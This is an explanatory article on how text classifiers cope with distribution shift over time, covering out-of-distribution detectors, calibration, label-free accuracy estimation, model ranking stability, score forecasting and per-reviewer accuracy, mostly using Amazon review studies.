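A classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. When there are two possible answers and z is the gap between their scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

If unfamiliar text made a model unsure, low confidence would show that a text was unfamiliar. Park and colleagues tested this on Amazon book reviews. They trained a small Transformer on 24,000 reviews from 2005, and it was 85.3% accurate on other reviews from that year. They then used detectors, which score how unfamiliar a text looks, to pick out reviews from 2006 to 2014.

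Some detectors use the model's confidence to identify unfamiliar reviews. The simplest flags any review on which confidence is low. ODIN does the same, but first rescales the model's scores and slightly alters the input, which is meant to widen the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar texts.

A distance-based detector uses a review's position in the model's internal representation instead of the model's confidence. It averages the positions of the positive and negative training reviews separately, then measures how far a new review lies from the nearer average. Park and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training reviews spread in each direction. A gap of 4 in a direction where the typical spread is 2 counts the same as a gap of 2 where the spread is 1.

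The table shows how well each detector distinguishes later reviews from those of 2005, measured by AUROC, which is the same metric as the AUC used for membership tests. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Year of the later reviews | Low confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| 2010 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 54.0 |
| 2012 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 63.3 |
| 2013 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 75.5 |
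| 2014 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 76.8 |

The confidence-based detectors did worse than chance because the model was more confident about later reviews. In its internal representation, these reviews lay further from the 2005 reviews, but also further from the boundary between positive and negative. Confidence depends on distance from that boundary, so it can be very high in a region where the model has had no training examples.

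Park and colleagues found the opposite with photographs. They trained another model to classify gender from photographs of 26-year-olds and tested it on younger faces, which fell between the two classes, so confidence dropped. For one-year-olds, the simple confidence detector had an AUROC of 80.7 and the distance-based detector only 51.2. A change to the training method raised the distance-based detector's AUROC to 90.3 and left the result for 2014 book reviews almost unchanged, at 76.7. Without that change, a developer would have had to know in advance which kind of shift to expect in order to choose the better detector.

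Even an AUROC of 76.8 is too low for judging single reviews. If the distances follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of 2005 reviews would catch only about 27% of those from 2014. Large samples make it much easier to detect a change in reviews as a whole. With 100,000 reviews from each period, chance would rarely move the AUROC more than about 0.3 points from 50 if nothing had changed.

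Park and colleagues report the model's accuracy only for 2005, so its higher confidence on later reviews may have been justified.

The result may also depend on the model. The paper describes a four-layer Transformer and mentions pretraining for the image models but not for this one. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) reports that language models without pretraining were often near or below chance at detecting unfamiliar text, and pretrained ones were far better.

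### Whether large models' confidence stays accurate

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy: of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

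For example, a model might classify 1,000 reviews. If it is 95% confident on 600 of them and gets 90% of those right, and is 70% confident on the other 400 and gets 68% of those right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points.

Recent tests of large models mostly change the task or language, not the date. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains models to estimate their confidence both before and after reasoning. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. For models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, the method had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on science and trivia questions than the best method that uses a single estimate. But confidence still differed from accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks.

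Confidence can also come from the probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these probabilities had an average ECE of 14 points on mathematics questions in several languages. A correction based on how consistently a model answers, trained on one group of languages and applied to another, reduced the error to 8 points. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the calibration and test texts come from the same distribution, and later reviews may come from a different one.

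*HALLMARK* (2026), which includes text written after training cut-offs, tests how well language models check citations, using 448 entries from computer science proceedings of 2024 and 2025. Only models with recent cut-offs did well, but Qwen3-235B did poorly even though its training data ran to June 2025. *HALLMARK* suggests that training a model to admit when it does not know matters more than a recent cut-off. This may not apply to reviews, because checking a citation depends on knowing that a paper exists.

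There seems to be no published test of whether a current chat model's confidence is as well calibrated on product reviews written after its cut-off as on earlier ones. A retailer could run one cheaply by grouping each month's reviews by the model's confidence and comparing its answers with the star ratings in each group.

### Estimating accuracy without star ratings

Confidence can sometimes help estimate accuracy even when it is poorly calibrated. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If a model is 80% accurate on labelled earlier reviews, the threshold is the confidence level it exceeds on 80% of them, say 0.7. If the model exceeds 0.7 on 84% of the later, unlabelled reviews, its estimated accuracy on them is 84%. In tests on images and text, these estimates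 were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

This method would probably have predicted an improvement on the book reviews from 2006 to 2014, where confidence rose. That prediction would be correct if the later reviews were easier to classify, as they were for BERT on Amazon and Yelp, but wrong if customers had begun to give fewer stars in reviews with the same wording.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem without assuming something about what has changed, because two different changes can produce the same texts but different error rates. Suppose the phrase "it's okay" appears in 10% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, and 20% of all reviews are negative. The phrase then appears in 14% of reviews. Of those, 43% are negative, so a model that labels them all positive is wrong 43% of the time.

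Later, the phrase appears in 18% of reviews. If people simply use it more often and it means the same as before (covariate shift), the model is still wrong on 43% of them. But the rise could also come from an increase in negative reviews from 20% to 40% of the total (label shift):

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 6% + 12% = 18%

In that case, two-thirds of the reviews with the phrase are negative, and the model is wrong on the same share of reviews with the phrase. A researcher who knew which change had happened could calculate the new error rate from the texts alone. Otherwise, the researcher needs labels for some later reviews. Product reviews already have labels, but someone would have to read and label a sample of customer emails.

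### Whether the best model on old text stays the best

Old scores might show which of several models will be most accurate, even if they cannot show how accurate a model will be. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images. In most comparisons, the results lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

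One comparison tested models that classified land use in satellite images, using training images from 2002–2013 and test images from 2016–2018. Accuracy on the later images was measured in the region where the models did worst. Across 162 models, a straight-line fit based on accuracy on the earlier images accounted for 98.4% of the variation in transformed later accuracy.

A close fit does not mean that accuracy holds up. Take this invented line:

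probit(later accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(earlier accuracy) − 0.1

A model that scored 80% on earlier text would score about 74.5% on later text, and one that scored 90% would score about 85.4%. Both lose around five points, but the better model stays ahead. If the same pattern holds for reviews, a retailer can use old scores to choose a model but needs later reviews to know how accurate it will be.

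Studies of text support this pattern for some tasks. In *GLUE-X* (2022), which covers 21 pretrained language models and eight classification tasks, scores on familiar and unfamiliar text usually rose together, but how closely depended on the unfamiliar dataset. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models on Amazon reviews and tested them on tweets, film reviews and deliberately difficult sentences. Models that scored higher on Amazon reviews also scored higher on the other texts, but by less than a point for each extra point on Amazon. One model was 90.9% accurate on Amazon reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, but 49.9% on tweets.

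For other tasks, the relationship was less regular. When models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar examples first fell and then rose as accuracy on familiar examples improved. Yuan and colleagues also found that small models fine-tuned on plenty of labelled data beat the large models of 2023 on familiar text, while large models given a few examples did better on unfamiliar text. A retailer that compared the two kinds of model only on familiar reviews could therefore have chosen the less accurate one for unfamiliar reviews.

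Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They repeatedly retrained only the final layer of ten pretrained models, for between one and ten passes through the data. For most of the ten models, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one.

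Researchers found a trade-off between scores on earlier and later text in one dataset split by time, the scientific paper titles from *Wild-Time*. They trained models with several methods, ten times each, and scored them after every pass through the data. The version that scored best on titles from the training years was often not the one that scored best on later titles. Choosing between training methods by their scores on the earlier years also gave worse results on later titles.

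The likely cause is a feature that makes a model more accurate on old data but less accurate on later data. If a brand made good headphones until 2020, a model trained on reviews from those years may learn to associate its name with five stars. This association raises accuracy on other reviews from the same years but causes errors if the brand's next headphones break easily. Teney and colleagues prove that adding such a feature to a simple linear model can lower its error on familiar data while raising it on unfamiliar data.

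Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these cases because researchers often keep only the version of each model that scores highest on familiar data, and so discard versions that might do better on unfamiliar data. They show this trade-off both between training methods and between versions of a model that differ only slightly, but they do not know how common it is.

The experiments on Amazon reviews suggest that large differences between models mostly persist on later reviews. Of the seven models from *Drift Happens* in the earlier table, only the top two swapped ranks between reviews from their own period and later ones. To choose between versions of one model, a retailer would do better to set aside the newest labelled reviews and compare the versions on those rather than on a random sample from all years.

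### Forecasting next year's score

Thomas and colleagues gave models a separate score for each year a test covered, instead of the single average developers often use, and tried to predict the next year's score. They used 13 open models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Llama families. Six of these can also reason step by step before answering, which made 19 versions. The 12 datasets included medical questions, patents, court decisions and scientific papers.

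For every target year with at least five years of earlier results, the model's score was forecast from those earlier scores alone and compared with its actual score. The same was done by month for the ten datasets with good enough dates. The table gives the average forecast error in points on a 100-point scale.

| Forecast based on | Error for next year | Error for next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 |
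| Straight line through earlier scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Predicting the next score from the latest year alone cut the error by about a third compared with using the average of all years. The average does badly when scores move steadily in one direction. If a model scores 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78 in successive years, its average is 74, but the next score is likely to be near 80. A straight line fitted to these scores would predict 80, but real scores fluctuate, and a line can extend a chance rise or fall into the future.

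Exponential smoothing is a compromise. Each new forecast combines the latest score with the previous forecast:

new forecast = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous forecast

When α is between 0 and 1, the older a score is, the less it counts. Chronos-2 is a general forecasting model trained on many kinds of time series. Both had a larger advantage over reusing the latest score in the monthly forecasts, probably because a single month's score is noisier than a year's.

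Thomas and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose models and measured each choice by its regret, which is how many points the chosen model scored below the best one available. For yearly forecasts, using the latest score or Chronos-2 roughly halved the share of choices with a regret of more than two points. The clearest case came from classifying scientific papers by title. Choosing by the all-years average meant picking Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 target years because of its lead in the early years, even though Qwen3 32B with step-by-step reasoning was the best model in ten of them.

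A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better choice of model. The latest month's score predicted the next month's score better than the long-run average did, but it was worse for choosing a model. Much of its advantage came from changes that affected every model. If the next month's questions are harder for all 19 models, a good forecast will reflect that, but the ranking stays the same. After Thomas and colleagues removed the error common to all models, the latest month's advantage over the average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2's advantage shrank only from 38.2% to 23.3%, and its forecasts did lead to better choices.

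Much of the text dates from before the models' training cut-offs, so these results are mainly about changes in the test material. To check whether recent scores also help after a cut-off, Thomas and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with dated results for 28 models. Forecasting from the latest month's score reduced the error by 45.1% compared with forecasting from the average of earlier months. The reduction was 39.0% when they used only months after each model's cut-off, both to make the forecast and to test it.

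Giving recent reviews more weight may help less for product reviews if scores change slowly. Still, a retailer estimating how well a model will do next year has little reason to weight reviews from 2015 as heavily as last year's.

### Large differences between reviewers

An average score also doesn't show how much accuracy varies between reviewers. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to predict star ratings from 245,502 Amazon reviews by 1,252 people, then tested it on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other people. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but it was 53.8% or lower for about a tenth of the reviewers in the test. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

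Some variation is inevitable with 75 reviews per person. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, but the actual figure is more than 11 points lower. If the model's accuracy across reviewers roughly follows a bell curve, the differences that remain after allowing for chance have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

Accuracy on Amazon reviews fell by about one point over time, while the gap between the average reviewer and the one at the 10th percentile was 18 points. The first figure is an average loss from using an old model and the second is a spread between people, so the effect of moving to new customers is a closer comparison. For reviewers who appeared in the training data, average accuracy was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%. For new reviewers, the average was 2.8 points lower. Koh and colleagues assigned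 reviewers to the two groups at random, so this drop mostly reflects the new reviewers' absence from the training data. It is more than twice the largest loss over time in their Amazon experiment.

Part of the gap may come from reviewers whose words do not show how many stars they gave. Koh and colleagues could not measure how much, because they had too few reviews per person to train a model for each reviewer. They tried four other training methods, including one that gave rare star ratings more weight, and all four lowered the 10th percentile slightly.

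Information about the reviewer does help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave a model 20 other reviews by the same reviewer, without their star ratings, alongside the review it had to rate. This raised both average and 10th-percentile accuracy. A reviewer's style apparently indicates something about how generously they rate, so at least part of the gap is not due to reviews that no model could rate correctly.

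Everyone in Koh and colleagues' data had written at least 150 reviews. Accuracy could vary either more or less widely among customers who review only occasionally.

### One point in a million reviews

For a business that uses a language model to classify a million reviews a month, a one-point fall in accuracy means 10,000 more errors a month. If the model predicts star ratings and its accuracy drops from 76% to 75%, errors rise from 240,000 to 250,000, or by about 4%. If it only separates complaints from praise and drops from 95% to 94%, errors rise from 50,000 to 60,000, or by 20%.

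The effect depends on the kind of error. If the model mislabels 5,000 more complaints as praise and 5,000 more positive reviews as complaints, the business's estimate of the share of unhappy customers does not change. If all 10,000 extra errors are complaints labelled as praise, and customers send 150,000 complaints a month, the business misses one more complaint in every 15.

Errors concentrated in one product or group of customers can do more harm than the average suggests. If accuracy dropped by 50 points on a new product that accounts for 2% of reviews, overall accuracy would fall by one point, but the business could withdraw a good product or keep selling a bad one. Overall accuracy would also fall by one point if accuracy dropped by 20 points for customers writing in a second language, who account for 5% of reviews. The business would then respond less well to those customers month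 after month.

Some serious failures barely affect average accuracy. Suppose 30 customers report that a new charger overheats, and the model labels all 30 reviews as positive because it misreads an unfamiliar term. Overall accuracy falls by 0.003 points. A business that uses the model to find safety problems therefore needs to test it separately on such reports.

With a million rated reviews, chance moves overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points in most months, so a one-point fall is easy to see. Accuracy for a single product is far less certain. With 100 reviews and a true accuracy of 76%, the 95% margin of error is about eight points. If the million reviews cover 10,000 such products, roughly 250 of them will score more than eight points too low by chance in any month. Only about six of those would do so again the next month, so a business can check the low-scoring products against new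 reviews before looking for a cause.
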